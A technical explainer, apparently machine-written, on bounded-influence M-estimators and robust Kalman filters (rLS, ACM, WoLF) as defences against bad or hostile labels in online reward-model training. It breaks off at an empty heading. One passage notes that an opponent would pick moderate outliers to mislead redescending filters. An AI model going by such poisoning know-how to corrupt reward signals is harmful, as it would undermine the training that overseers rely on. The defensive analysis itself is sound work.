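# Bounded-influence online updates as a defence against outliers in streaming human feedback for reward models

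## What are reward models, outliers and bounded influence?

A reward model is a neural network that learns to score an AI system's outputs from people's choices between pairs of outputs. Developers use its scores to train language models, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some of the choices will be wrong, because a rater was careless or because someone wanted to mislead the model. Statisticians have worked since the 1960s on estimates that stay reliable when some of the data are wrong. One family of their methods has bounded influence, meaning that no single observation, however extreme, can move the estimate by more than a fixed amount. Several of these methods process observations one at a time, as they arrive, and some recent reward models learn the same way. No published study appears to have tested the two together on human comparisons, so the case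 for or against combining them has to draw on each field separately.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

A person sees a prompt and two responses, A and B, and picks one. The label y is 1 if the pick is A and 0 if it is B. The reward model gives each response a score, and the reward difference z is the score of A minus the score of B. To turn z into a prediction, most work in the field relies on the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, under which the person picks A with probability

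p = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give p = 0.5, a lead of 2 for A gives 0.88, and a lead of 6 gives 0.998. Predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes none of them.

Training adjusts the model to make the observed labels more probable. The logistic loss of one comparison is −log p if the person picked A and −log(1 − p) if the person picked B. Since the slope of σ at z is p(1 − p), the derivative of the loss with respect to z is p − y for either label. At z = 2, a label for A gives a derivative of −0.12 and a label for B gives 0.88. An optimiser moves z against the derivative, so each label pushes the reward difference in proportion to y − p, the label minus the prediction, and a label the model gave a high probability has little effect. *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) studies a linear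 version, in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features taken from a language model without its last layer. The gradient for the weights is then p − y times the features of A minus those of B.

### Stored labels and streams

The simplest way to use such labels is to collect a large set, store it and fit the reward model to all of it. Each pass of the optimiser then covers every label, and storage grows with the number of labels. An online method adjusts the weights when a label arrives, then discards the label. Li and colleagues give a one-pass method for feedback that arrives while a model is in use. Its storage stays constant, and its computing time grows in proportion to the number of labels, T. An earlier method that they compare it with refits the model as labels arrive and takes time of order T² log T.

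Streaming is attractive because it can lower costs and speed up learning. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, compared several training regimes. Offline training began only after all choices had been gathered. Periodic training fitted a fresh reward model to all the choices so far after every 400 batches of 64 prompts. Online training updated the existing reward model and the language model after each batch. The best online algorithm, which also used the reward model's uncertainty to decide which responses to compare, needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline training on 200,000. However, the researchers simulated these choices by drawing each label from a Bradley–Terry probability computed by a larger reward model, so the stream contained the ordinary randomness of the Bradley–Terry model but no careless or hostile raters.

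A stored dataset makes it easier to deal with such raters. After ten thousand comparisons, a batch procedure can return to the seventeenth, recompute p with the current weights and find that the label conflicts with nearly all the later ones. A one-pass method has to judge the seventeenth label using a model trained on only sixteen others, and it can't remove the label's effect on the weights later unless the label was kept. Periodic retraining allows old labels to be rechecked, but it requires training a new model each time.

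### Contaminated data and the ψ function

The standard description of bad data goes back to a 1964 paper by the Swiss statistician Peter Huber. Each observation comes with probability 1 − ε from the distribution that the analyst assumes, and with probability ε from somewhere else entirely:

F = (1 − ε)Φ + εH.

Here Φ is the normal distribution and H is arbitrary and unknown. In this model, an outlier is a draw from H that lies far from the rest. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, regards Huber's article as the founding paper of the field because it gave the first general mathematical definition of a model that is only approximately valid.

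The ordinary average does badly under contamination because it minimises a sum of squares. As Schick and Mitter, in *Robust Recursive Estimation in the Presence of Heavy-Tailed Observation Noise*, explain, squaring a large number makes it larger still, and one outlier is then likely to dominate all other observations. Huber's remedy was to replace the square by some other function ρ. An M-estimator is the value θ that minimises the sum of ρ(x − θ) over the data. Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, give the equivalent condition in terms of the slope of ρ, which statisticians write as ψ: for a convex ρ, the estimate is the θ at which

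Σ ψ(x − θ) = 0.

One can think of ψ(r) as the pull of a residual r on the estimate, which settles where the pulls balance. If ψ(r) = r, the estimate is the average. Huber clipping keeps ψ(r) = r for residuals up to a threshold c in absolute value and uses c, with the sign of r, for anything larger. A redescending rule reduces the pull of very large residuals back to zero. The best-known example, due to John Tukey, is ψ(r) = r(1 − r²/c²)² for residuals up to c in absolute value and zero beyond. Klooster and Nielsen (2025), in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination*, list the usual thresholds, 1.345 for Huber and 4.685 for Tukey, in units of the spread of the good data. With these values, both estimators keep 95% of the average's efficiency when the data are perfectly normal, which is equivalent to losing about one observation in twenty.

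An invented example shows the difference. Nine good readings are −1, −0.7, −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, and a tenth reading is 100. We assume the spread of good readings is known to be 1.

- The average is 100/10 = 10, a value nowhere near any of the readings.
- Under Huber clipping the bad reading pulls with a force of 1.345, and at an estimate θ the nine good ones together pull back with 9θ. The balance is at 1.345/9, or 0.15.
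- Under Tukey's rule the bad reading does not pull at all, and the estimate is 0.

Had the bad reading been 1,000, the average would be 100 and the other two estimates would not have changed. More bad readings, all at 100, give the following:

| Bad readings beside the nine good ones | Average | Huber clipping | Tukey's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 6 | 40 | 1.02 | 0 |
| 8 | 47.1 | 1.60 | 0 |
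| 10 | 52.6 | 98.8 | 100 |

Redescending rules have an advantage over clipping when errors all lie on one side. With ninety good readings and ten readings of 100, the same proportions as before, the clipped estimate is still 0.15, so collecting more data of the same quality does not remove the bias. Klooster and Nielsen prove this more generally. Under one-sided contamination, the Huber estimator stays bounded but does not converge to the true value. Tukey's redescending estimator does converge to it, provided that the outliers are far enough out and not too numerous, and that the scale estimate stabilises.

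A redescending rule can, however, have more than one balance point. In the example with a single bad reading, θ = 100 also satisfies the equation, because the bad reading then has a residual of zero and the nine good readings are too far away to exert any pull. A batch computation can compare the two solutions and choose θ = 0, which has the smaller total ρ. A procedure that only makes small changes to its current estimate cannot make that comparison. Schick and Mitter also object to the crudest rules of this type, which discard every reading beyond a cut-off. Under these rules, the estimate jumps when a reading crosses the cut-off, and any information in the discarded readings is lost.

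### Influence and breakdown

The influence function makes "what one observation can do" precise. Let T(F) be the estimate that a procedure gives for data with distribution F. Mix in a small share ε of observations that all sit at one point x, and divide the resulting change in the estimate by ε:

IF(x) = lim (ε → 0) [T((1 − ε)F + εδₓ) − T(F)] / ε,

where δₓ stands for a distribution concentrated at x. This is the definition in *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025), which calls it a Gâteaux derivative, that is, a derivative in the direction of the contamination. For an M-estimator the influence function is generally proportional to ψ, as *A Unified Representation of Density-Power-Based Divergences Reducible to M-Estimation* (2025) notes, so a graph of ψ already shows the answer. The line for the average rises without limit. Huber's levels off, and Tukey's returns to zero. For normal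 data and c = 1.345 the ceiling of Huber's influence function works out at about 1.64, which means that a 1% share of outliers can shift the estimate by roughly 0.016 times the spread.

That calculation holds only for tiny shares of bad data. For larger shares, the relevant measure is the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad data that can move the estimate arbitrarily far. A single bad reading can do this to the average. Klooster and Nielsen give a breakdown point of one half for Huber's estimator and, in general, somewhat less for redescending estimators, where it depends on how the good data are distributed. No sensible estimator of a central value can have a breakdown point above one half, because beyond that the bad readings are the majority. The last row of the table shows this breakdown, with ten bad readings and nine good ones.

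Ke and Avella Medina call the breakdown point intuitive but very pessimistic, because it essentially describes worst cases of contamination. They ask how many observations someone must change to move the estimate by a prescribed amount. In the invented example, one bad reading out of 100 moves the average past 1, but it takes six to move the clipped estimate that far. This count is arguably more relevant than the breakdown point for a reward model, because even a modest shift can change which of two responses scores higher.

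### The same rules, one observation at a time

An average does not require stored data. When reading number n arrives, the new average is the old one plus 1/n times the difference between the reading and the old average. Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro studied recursions of this type in 1951 under the name of stochastic approximation. The steps must shrink, but at the right rate. West (1982), in *Aspects of recursive Bayesian estimation*, states the usual conditions: the steps add up to infinity, so that the estimate can travel any distance, and their squares have a finite sum, so that the noise dies out. To make the recursion robust, one puts ψ around the residual:

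new estimate = old estimate + step × ψ(observation − old estimate).

Martin and Masreliez (1975), in *Robust estimation via stochastic approximation*, showed that with a suitable ψ and step constant, the recursion has the best possible worst-case long-run variance over a family of symmetric noise distributions that have the same probability outside a fixed interval. Polyak and Tsypkin (1980), in *Robust pseudogradient adaptation algorithms*, obtained a similar result for a problem closer to training a reward model. They minimise a function whose gradient can be observed only with noise, and the user need not know the exact noise distribution. According to Uosaki and Oumi (1991), in *Convergence Analysis of Robust Recursive Identification Method for Linear Stochastic Models*, Polyak and Tsypkin left the convergence of their related method for linear systems partly open because it involved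 approximations that were hard to analyse.

These statements apply to very long streams. West warns that schemes built for such optimality may perform poorly in small samples, and notes that the influence function describes an infinitely large sample. On a stream, the effect an observation can have depends on the estimate at the time it arrives, and so on all the earlier data. This setting is worse than a batch fit in two ways.

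One of them is the scale. A residual is "large" only relative to the spread of the good data, which nobody knows in advance. In the example above, the outlier inflates the standard deviation of all ten readings to 31.6. A Huber threshold of 1.345 times that figure gives an estimate of 4.7, so nearly half of the outlier's effect on the mean remains. A batch procedure can instead use the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the readings from their own median. Multiplied by 1.48, the usual correction for normal data, it gives a spread of 0.82 and an estimate of 0.125. But an exact median requires the stored readings. On a stream, the scale has to be estimated from the same residuals that the threshold is applied to. A starting scale that is too high lets outliers through, and one that is too low makes the rule clip or ignore good data. Klooster and Nielsen show that a redescending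 estimator can even lose its boundedness when the scale is too small.

Cipra, Rubio and Canal (1993), in *Recursive Estimation in Autoregressive Models with Additive Outliers*, tried a simple solution. Their scale estimate is a weighted average of the previous estimate (90%) and the size of the latest residual after clipping (10%). They tested it on a simulated series in which each value is half the previous one plus noise, with an error of 10 added to every twentieth measurement. The true scale was 1, but the estimate still rose from about 0.9 to more than 1.5 between steps 70 and 80. By step 100 it was within 3% of the true value.

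The other weakness is dependence on the starting point. Suppose the reading of 100 comes first and becomes the initial estimate, with steps of 1/n afterwards. The plain average recovers, falling to 10 after nine good readings and 0.1 after 999. The clipped recursion can move by at most 1.345/n at a time, so it is still at 97.4 after nine good readings and about 91 after 999. Getting halfway back to zero would take about 2 × 10¹⁶ readings. Tukey's rule never moves, because from 100 it treats every good reading as an outlier. If the recursion starts at 0 instead, the clipped estimate ends less than 0.5 from zero whatever order the ten readings arrive in. The cap that limits the damage from a bad observation therefore also slows recovery from a bad estimate, and the convergence theorems offer little reassurance on any realistic time scale.

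This case is deliberately extreme. Cipra and colleagues started their own procedure from four different guesses for the coefficient, between −0.8 and 0.8, when the true value was 0.5. After ten steps the estimates lay between 0.41 and 0.69, and after a hundred between 0.48 and 0.52. Moderate starting errors therefore seem to fade, at least in that one simulated series. Part of the remedy is to adapt the step size, or gain, to the data. Martin and Masreliez obtained their good small-sample results with such a gain, and West lets the gain rise again after a surprising observation instead of shrinking it on a fixed schedule. Both ideas lead towards the Kalman filter, which computes its gain from a running measure of how uncertain its estimate is.

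## How does a robust filter limit what one observation can do?

The Kalman filter, which R. E. Kalman published in 1960, estimates a hidden quantity from noisy measurements that arrive one at a time. It corrects its estimate in proportion to the gap between each measurement and its prediction, so a single outlier can move the estimate any distance. Robust versions keep most of Kalman's recursion but change how it uses each measurement.

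### The Kalman filter

A state-space model has one equation for the hidden state θ and one for the measurement y. In the simplest case both are single numbers:

θₜ = F θₜ₋₁ + vₜ

yₜ = θₜ + εₜ

F describes how the state carries over from one step to the next, v is a random change with variance Q, and ε is measurement noise with variance R. Both v and ε are normal with mean zero, and the user must know F, Q and R. In larger problems the state is a vector, a matrix H specifies which combination of its entries the instrument measures, and matrices replace the numbers in the formulas below.

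The filter keeps a mean m and a variance P for the state. The predict step moves both forward in time:

m⁻ = F m,  P⁻ = F² P + Q.

The term Q makes the estimate less certain, because the state may have changed since the last measurement. When y arrives, the update step computes the innovation e = y − m⁻, which is the measurement minus the filter's prediction of it, and corrects the estimate:

K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + R),  m = m⁻ + K e,  P = (1 − K) P⁻.

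The gain K is close to 1 when the prediction is much less certain than the measurement, and close to 0 when the prediction is much more certain. If the model is right and the noise is normal, no other method has a smaller mean squared error.

An ordinary Kalman filter corrects its estimate by K e. The gain K does not depend on the measurement y, so doubling the innovation e doubles the correction, without limit. For example, if the predicted mean is 0 and the predicted variance and noise variance are both 1, the gain is 0.5 and the innovation should have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. A measurement of 20 is then about 14 standard deviations from the predicted mean, but the filter still moves its estimate to 10. It also lowers its variance from 1 to 0.5, as it would after a measurement of 0.1, because the formula for the variance P does not include y.

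An outlier also affects later estimates. Franek (2002), in *On Improving Sensitivity of the Kalman Filter*, derives that each later step multiplies an error in the estimate by (1 − K)F. In his simulation, the state was F = 0.65 times its previous value plus noise of variance 1, and the measurement noise had variance 2. He shifted the 25th observation up by 10 and the 75th down by 5, and in both cases the effect took nine more observations to vanish to the third decimal place. This is consistent with the formula, since the gain K settles at about 0.40 in this model, so a shift of 10 moves the estimate by 4 and each later step leaves 39% of the error.

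The state in Franek's model depends little on its distant past, so the effect of a bad observation fades quickly. If the hidden quantity never changes (F = 1 and Q = 0), the filter becomes a running average, and a shift of size a in one observation still contributes about a/n to the estimate after n observations.

### Outliers in the measurement and in the state

A. J. Fox distinguished two kinds of outlier in time series in 1972, and later writers added another. Ruckdeschel (2010), in *Optimally Robust Kalman Filtering*, defines all of them as mixtures like Huber's contamination model, with r for the share of bad values and G for their unknown distribution:

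- additive outlier: εₜ ~ (1 − r) N(0, R) + r G
- innovation outlier: vₜ ~ (1 − r) N(0, Q) + r G
- substitutive outlier: yₜ ~ (1 − r) (ideal distribution of yₜ) + r G

An additive outlier is a gross error in one measurement that leaves the hidden state unchanged. An innovation outlier is a jump in the state itself, so it also affects later measurements. Time-series writers also call v an innovation, and "innovation" here refers to v, not to the filter's e. Ruckdeschel simulated both kinds in a random walk with unit variances, making 10% of the errors about 10 in size. The additive outliers appear as isolated spikes, whereas the series stays at its new level after each innovation outlier. If |F| < 1, the effect of the jump decays geometrically instead.

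A user wants the filter to ignore a spike and follow a jump, but when a surprising measurement arrives, there is no way to tell from it alone which has happened. The filters described here treat every surprising measurement as a spike.

A substitutive outlier replaces the measurement. Ruckdeschel also assumes that the replacement is independent of the true state and so carries no information about it, whereas a reading with an additive error still contains the true signal. This makes substitution easier to analyse. For strictly additive errors, statisticians have only partial results about the best filter, although they know that it redescends in the normal case.

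### A bounded score in place of the innovation

In 1975 C. J. Masreliez worked out what the update becomes when the measurement noise is not normal. Spangl (2025), in *Robust Filtering for Linear State-space Models with Non-propagating Outliers*, restates his theorem. Suppose the prediction for the state is normal with mean m⁻ and variance P⁻. Let f be the probability density of the next measurement given all the earlier ones, and define its score as Ψ(y) = −d/dy log f(y). Then

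m = m⁻ + P⁻ Ψ(y),  P = P⁻ − (P⁻)² Ψ′(y).

The score is the rate at which the log-density falls as y moves outwards. For normal noise it equals e/(P⁻ + R), and the two formulas reduce to Kalman's. For noise with heavier tails, the density falls more slowly far out, so the score and the correction are smaller there. The variance P now depends on the data because its formula includes the score's derivative, Ψ′, so a measurement in a region where the score has flattened adds little certainty.

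A mixture of two normal distributions, one narrow and one wide, is a natural choice for the noise, but it reduces an outlier's influence without bounding it. In the invented case above, if 10% of the measurements have a noise variance of 100 instead of 1, the score far from the prediction is e/101, compared with e/2 for the plain filter. A measurement of 20 then moves the estimate by only 0.2. The score still grows in proportion to e, however, so a measurement of 2,000 moves the estimate by 20. Ruckdeschel excludes normal mixtures from his class of robust filters for this reason.

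Masreliez and R. D. Martin took the further step in 1977 of replacing the score by a bounded ψ function, of the kind used for M-estimators. Write S = P⁻ + R for the variance of the innovation and s = e/√S for the standardised innovation. The update is

m = m⁻ + (P⁻/√S) ψ(s),  P = P⁻ − ((P⁻)²/S) ψ′(s).

Filters of this family go by the name of approximate conditional-mean (ACM) filters. Spangl uses a redescending function due to Hampel. In one of his settings ψ(s) equals s up to 2.5, falls in a straight line from there, and stays at zero beyond 5. The filter then passes through three regimes:

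- Up to 2.5 standard deviations, ψ′ is 1 and the update is Kalman's.
- Between 2.5 and 5 the correction shrinks. Since ψ′ is −1 here, the variance goes up, and the estimate ends less certain than it was before the measurement.
- Beyond 5 both ψ and ψ′ are zero, and the mean and variance stay at their predicted values, as if no measurement had arrived.

The rise in variance makes sense, since a moderately strange reading is a reason to doubt the prediction. The sudden changes in ψ′, however, cause practical problems. For measurements with several components, Spangl computed the derivatives numerically. In one example the innovation was 5.00018, just outside the cut-off, where the derivative should be zero. The computation instead returned small non-zero entries that were not symmetric, although a covariance matrix must be. His alternative version replaces ψ′(s) with ψ(s)/s, which has no jumps.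 This also removes the rise in variance, because the ratio is never negative.

Masreliez's theorem assumes that the prediction is normally distributed. But Ruckdeschel proves that once a filter has used a bounded correction, its prediction errors can't follow a normal distribution and don't approach one in the long run. The theorem's formulas are therefore approximate from the second step onwards.

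### Clipping the correction

Ruckdeschel's own proposal, the robust least squares (rLS) filter, is simpler. It computes the Kalman correction K e and shortens it when it is longer than a fixed height b:

m = m⁻ + K e × min(1, b/|K e|).

If the state is a vector, clipping shortens the correction without changing its direction. The recursion for P is the same as in the plain filter. When the state and measurement are single numbers, clipping the correction at b is the same as clipping the innovation at b/K. In the invented example, limiting the innovation to two standard deviations (2.83) corresponds to b = 1.41, so a measurement of 20 moves the estimate to 1.41.

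Ruckdeschel's minimax theorem gives a strong justification for clipping the correction. Suppose that up to a share r of the measurements are substitutive outliers. For a single update, the rule with the smallest worst-case mean squared error under such contamination is to clip the ideal correction, which is the conditional expectation of the state given the measurement. For normal variables the ideal correction is K e, so the best rule is exactly rLS. The proof also shows that, among all updates with the same cap on the correction, clipping loses the least accuracy on clean data.

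The height b expresses how much protection the user wants. In Ruckdeschel (2010), in *Optimally Robust Kalman Filtering at Work*, one proposal is to fix a tolerated loss δ, which he likens to an insurance premium, and to solve for the b at which

mean squared error of rLS on clean data = (1 + δ) × mean squared error of the Kalman filter.

For the invented case this works out cheaply. Clipping at two standard deviations costs a premium of about 1.2%, and a user willing to pay 5% can lower b from 1.41 to 1.04. The other proposal starts from the share r of bad measurements and chooses b so that

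(1 − r) E(|K e| − b)₊ = r b,

where (·)₊ is the amount by which the correction exceeds b, or zero if it does not. Protection against 10% of substituted values needs b = 0.81 in the invented case, at a premium of 11%. Few users know r. If they can name a range for it, Ruckdeschel suggests the b whose efficiency, compared with that of a filter tuned to the true r, is least bad over the range.

The minimax result holds exactly only for the first update, because the prediction errors are no longer normal afterwards. Ruckdeschel extends it to later steps by allowing a larger class of contaminations, but the extension requires a condition that he has not proved in general. He takes the filter's good performance in simulations as a sign that the ideal correction stays close to linear.

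Holding b constant can also let outliers through. When the hidden state hardly changes, the gain shrinks as data accumulate. With a gain of 1/1,000 and b = 1.41, an innovation of 1,000 produces a correction of 1, which is not clipped. The user therefore has to recompute b as the gain falls. If the gain soon settles at a constant value, a few computations before the filter starts are enough.

### Inflating the noise of a surprising measurement

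A third approach leaves the correction formula alone and changes the noise variance that goes into it. The weighted observation likelihood filter (WoLF) comes from Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes*. They multiply the log-likelihood of each measurement by a weight W², which lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the innovation. For normal noise this is equivalent to dividing R by W². One step of the filter runs as follows:

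1. Predict m⁻ and P⁻ as usual.
2. Compute the innovation e and from it the weight W² = 1/(1 + e²/c²).
3. Replace R by R/W².
4. Carry out the ordinary Kalman update with the new R.

The constant c is a soft threshold. An innovation equal to c doubles the noise variance, and one ten times as large multiplies it by 101. In the invented case with c = 2, a measurement of 20 raises the noise variance from 1 to 101. The gain drops to 1/102 and the estimate moves to 0.20. The variance of the estimate falls only from 1 to 0.99, so the bad reading adds almost no certainty. A cruder variant sets W to 1 when the squared standardised error is below a limit and otherwise sets W to 0, which discards the measurement.

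Duran-Martin and colleagues point out that for linear dynamics, the smooth version makes the same correction to the mean as an update West derived in 1981 from Cauchy-distributed noise. Their derivation also covers the hard cut-off and nonlinear models. For nonlinear models, the user applies the extended Kalman filter, which replaces curved functions with straight-line approximations around the current estimate.

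To state what robustness means here, they use the posterior influence function. Let y be the measurement that should have arrived and yᶜ the contaminated one, and compare the filter's distribution for the state after each of them:

PIF(yᶜ) = KL( p(θ | yᶜ, earlier data) ‖ p(θ | y, earlier data) ).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The classical influence function measures only changes in the estimate, whereas the PIF also measures false changes in certainty. By their definition, the filter is robust if the PIF stays below some finite limit for every yᶜ.

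Their theorem shows that the PIF of the Kalman filter and the extended Kalman filter grows without limit, with the square of the error. WoLF's PIF is bounded whenever W and W²‖y‖ are both bounded over all possible measurements. The condition on W²‖y‖ limits how far the mean can move, and the condition on W stops a strange measurement from making the filter arbitrarily certain. The smooth weight easily satisfies both, because its W² falls like 1/e², so W²‖y‖ tends to zero. Huber clipping amounts to a W² that falls like 1/|e|, which is just fast enough to keep W²‖y‖ bounded.

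In the invented case, if the true measurement was 0 and the filter receives 20, the PIF of the Kalman filter is 100. For rLS with b = 1.41, the PIF is 2 and stays at 2 for any larger measurement. For WoLF with c = 2, it is 0.19 and cannot exceed about 0.55 for any measurement.

The theorem bounds the effect of one contaminated measurement after a given history, with H held fixed. It does not bound the combined effect of a run of bad measurements. The bound also changes with H, so some measurements can move the state further than others.

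### The same measurement under each rule

The table gives the updated estimate for the invented case, with the updated variance in brackets. The predicted mean is 0, and the predicted variance and the noise variance are both 1. The ACM column uses Hampel's function with limits 2.5 and 5.

| Measurement | Kalman | rLS, b = 1.41 | ACM | WoLF, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 (0.50) | 0.50 (0.50) | 0.50 (0.50) | 0.44 (0.56) |
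| 3 | 1.50 (0.50) | 1.41 (0.50) | 1.50 (0.50) | 0.71 (0.76) |
| 5 | 2.50 (0.50) | 1.41 (0.50) | 1.04 (1.50) | 0.61 (0.88) |
| 20 | 10.00 (0.50) | 1.41 (0.50) | 0.00 (1.00) | 0.20 (0.99) |
| 200 | 100.00 (0.50) | 1.41 (0.50) | 0.00 (1.00) | 0.02 (1.00) |

WoLF's apparent advantage comes at c = 2, which is a severe setting. It shrinks the response even to an ordinary measurement of 1, and on clean data it raises the mean squared error of this update by about 17%, against 1.2% for rLS. A fairer comparison sets c to about 5.4, which gives both methods the same increase in error on clean data. The measurement of 20 then moves the WoLF estimate by 1.3, hardly less than the 1.41 of rLS. The most harmful measurement, at about 7.6, moves it by 1.9, which exceeds the rLS cap of 1.41. Ruckdeschel's result about caps implies that no rule can have a lower cap than clipping for the same loss on clean data.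 WoLF does better only at extreme values, where its correction fades towards zero while that of rLS stays at the cap.

Under rLS, any measurement beyond 2.83 has the maximum effect on the estimate. Under the ACM filter, the maximum effect comes from a measurement of 3.5, which moves the estimate by 1.77, more than any measurement can under rLS. Someone who wanted to mislead an ACM filter or WoLF would therefore avoid extreme values and choose one at the peak of the curve.

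The variances in brackets matter most when the filter's own estimate is wrong. In the earlier stream that began with a bad reading of 100, the clipped recursion could hardly recover. An rLS filter that recomputes b from a fixed premium behaves in the same way, because its variance keeps shrinking while it clips reading after reading. WoLF with c = 2 gets halfway back to zero after about 1,250 readings, which is still far slower than the plain average. Each reading moves the estimate by only about 0.04, but the discounted readings barely reduce the filter's variance, so its gain hardly falls.

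The ACM filter with a hard cut-off never recovers if the state is constant. If the state can drift, P⁻ grows by Q each time the filter ignores an observation, until the innovation is no longer extreme relative to P⁻. With Q = 1 this takes about 400 steps.

### How the filters compare in experiments

Ruckdeschel compared several filters on a simulated random walk of about fifty steps with unit variances. He placed additive outliers at observations 10, 15 and 23. In a separate run he disturbed the state instead, with a short trend and a shift in level. Besides the Kalman, rLS and ACM filters he included a median filter, which fits local levels and trends by repeated medians and needs no state-space model. The mean squared errors were:

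| | Kalman | rLS | ACM | Median filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 1.41 |
| Additive outliers | 15.25 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 1.79 |
| Changes in the state | 1.04 | 6.54 | 25.19 | 1.36 |

The figures come from a single simulated path, so the gap between 0.91 and 0.82 means little, but the differences between rows are too large to be due to chance. Three bad measurements multiply the Kalman filter's error by about 26 and barely affect the robust filters. When the state moves, bounded corrections follow it too slowly, and the ACM filter has the largest error because it ignores the new level for as long as that level looks extreme.

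Spangl's larger simulations confirm that rLS can perform worse than ACM filters. He extended the ACM filter to measurements with several components and tested it on three state-space models with additive outliers. In one model, the noise variances of the two components were 2 and 0.5 for good measurements and 100 for bad ones. The new filters beat both the Kalman filter and rLS. Ruckdeschel had already offered an explanation for such results, which is that large outliers are the worst case for rLS, whereas a redescending filter such as the ACM filter does worst with moderate values near the peak of ψ. Simulations with large outliers therefore favour the ACM filter, but an opponent trying to defeat it would choose moderate values. Ruckdeschel adds that these moderate outliers are much harder to spot by looking at the data.

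Duran-Martin and colleagues tested WoLF on a standard problem, tracking an object that moves in two dimensions. They ran 500 simulated trials of 1,000 steps each, under two types of bad measurement. In one, all the noise followed a Student distribution with 2.01 degrees of freedom, which produces frequent extremes. In the other, 5% of the measurements were centred on twice the true position. They compared WoLF with two variational filters, which also estimate the noise level, or the chance that a measurement is an outlier, by iterating at every step. Under Student noise, both versions of WoLF followed the object more closely than the variational filters, which did about as well as the plain Kalman filter. With the doubled positions, WoLF and one variational filter succeeded, while the other variational filter failed.

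WoLF took no longer than the Kalman filter in either setting. One variational filter took 2.0 times as long under Student noise and 3.7 times as long with doubled positions; the other took 1.2 and 5.3 times as long. The hard cut-off rejected about 7% of the good measurements in the runs with doubled positions, so a few trials ended with very large errors.

In these tests the researchers tuned each filter on the first trial by minimising its error against the true positions. The true state is unknown on a real stream, so it matters how much a poor threshold increases the error. They tested this in a simulated atmosphere with 100 variables, where each reading had a 0.1% chance of being replaced by 100. They compared a filter that clips innovations at c with versions of WoLF that discard innovations beyond c. At the best threshold, the clipping filter and one of the discarding versions performed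 almost identically. At other thresholds the clipping filter deteriorated more, because it still makes a correction of size c at every outlier, and that correction grows with c. The test did not include the smooth weight, so it supports discarding outliers over clipping them, but does not support WoLF in general.

All of these filters also take the noise variance R as known. Franek estimated it from the innovations as the data streamed in, using a deliberately simple formula. After 100 observations, his estimate was 3.03 on clean data and 2.96 on the data with two outliers, when the true value was 2. The outliers did not visibly worsen the estimate, which was about 50% too high in both cases. His filter still detected both outliers and recovered from them within two steps, compared with nine for the plain filter, but it also raised one false alarm.

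*Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (Duran-Martin, 2025) applies WoLF's weight to an exponentially weighted moving average and runs it on five years of Dow Jones returns that contain two erroneous entries. It also combines WoLF with a detector of abrupt changes on a regression problem with heavy-tailed noise. Without the robust update, the detector split the stream into too many segments.

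In their experiments closest to training a reward model, Duran-Martin and colleagues treated the weights of a neural network as the hidden state. They trained a network with 20 hidden units, one example at a time, on public regression datasets of 308 to 45,730 examples. They used a clean tenth of each dataset to set the scale. In the rest, each target had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random number between −50 and 50. On one dataset, Kin8nm, the extended Kalman filter had three times the typical prediction error of WoLF at a similar speed. Online gradient descent had twice WoLF's error but was 40% faster. The variational filters matched WoLF's accuracy but took 6 and 12 times as long. When they varied the share of bad targets from 0 to 45% without retuning, the errors of all the robust filters rose more slowly than those of the extended Kalman filter and gradient descent.

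The bad targets in this test were easy to recognise because good targets lay roughly between 0 and 1 after scaling, and about 99% of the random replacements fell outside that range. In a smaller regression with one input, the researchers presented the examples in order of their input value. Every method did worst at the start, when too little data had arrived to tell good measurements from bad ones.

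## How can a reward model be updated by a filter?

In the neural-network experiments with WoLF, the hidden state was the network's weights and the measurement was a number. A filter can train a reward model in the same way if the measurement is a person's choice between two outputs. The hidden state is the model's parameter vector θ, and the Bradley–Terry probability links it to the choice. Because this probability is a nonlinear function of the parameters, the update needs the extended Kalman filter.

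### The update for one comparison

The filter stores an estimate m of the parameters and a covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each parameter, and the other entries record how errors in different parameters are related. Between labels, m stays the same and Σ grows by a small matrix Q, which allows for drift in people's preferences. When a label y for outputs A and B arrives, one step runs as follows:

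1. Score A and B with the current parameters m, take the reward difference z, and compute p = σ(z).
2. Compute g, the gradient of z with respect to the parameters. It equals the gradient of A's score minus the gradient of B's.
3. Approximate the probability near m by the tangent p + p(1 − p) gᵀ(θ − m), where p(1 − p) is the slope of σ.
4. Apply the Kalman formulas with y − p as the innovation and p(1 − p)gᵀ as the measurement matrix H.

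The formulas also need a noise variance for the label. A label is either 0 or 1, so its noise cannot be normal, and the user has to choose a variance to stand in for the real randomness. A constant V gives the constant-noise update:

m_new = m + p(1 − p) Σg (y − p) / (V + p²(1 − p)² gᵀΣg).

The quantity gᵀΣg is the filter's variance for the reward difference. The alternative is to use the variance that a 0-or-1 label really has under the Bradley–Terry model, which is p(1 − p). One factor of p(1 − p) then cancels, leaving the Bernoulli update:

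m_new = m + Σg (y − p) / (1 + p(1 − p) gᵀΣg).

The covariance shrinks in both cases. For the Bernoulli update the new matrix is

Σ_new = Σ − p(1 − p) Σg gᵀΣ / (1 + p(1 − p) gᵀΣg).

Neither this formula nor its constant-noise counterpart contains the label y, so a wrong label reduces the variance as much as a right one, as in the ordinary Kalman filter.

The two updates can differ considerably. If A and B have equal scores, gᵀΣg is 1 and the person picks A, the Bernoulli update raises the reward difference by 0.40, while the constant-noise update with V = 0.07 raises it by 0.94. When the filter is already fairly certain, the constant-noise step is about p(1 − p)/V times the Bernoulli step. For V = 0.07, this ratio is 3.6 at p = 0.5, 1 at p = 0.92 and 0.14 at p = 0.99. With a constant variance, the model therefore learns fastest from close comparisons and very little from those with a near-certain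 prediction, even when the label contradicts that prediction.

### The link to gradient descent

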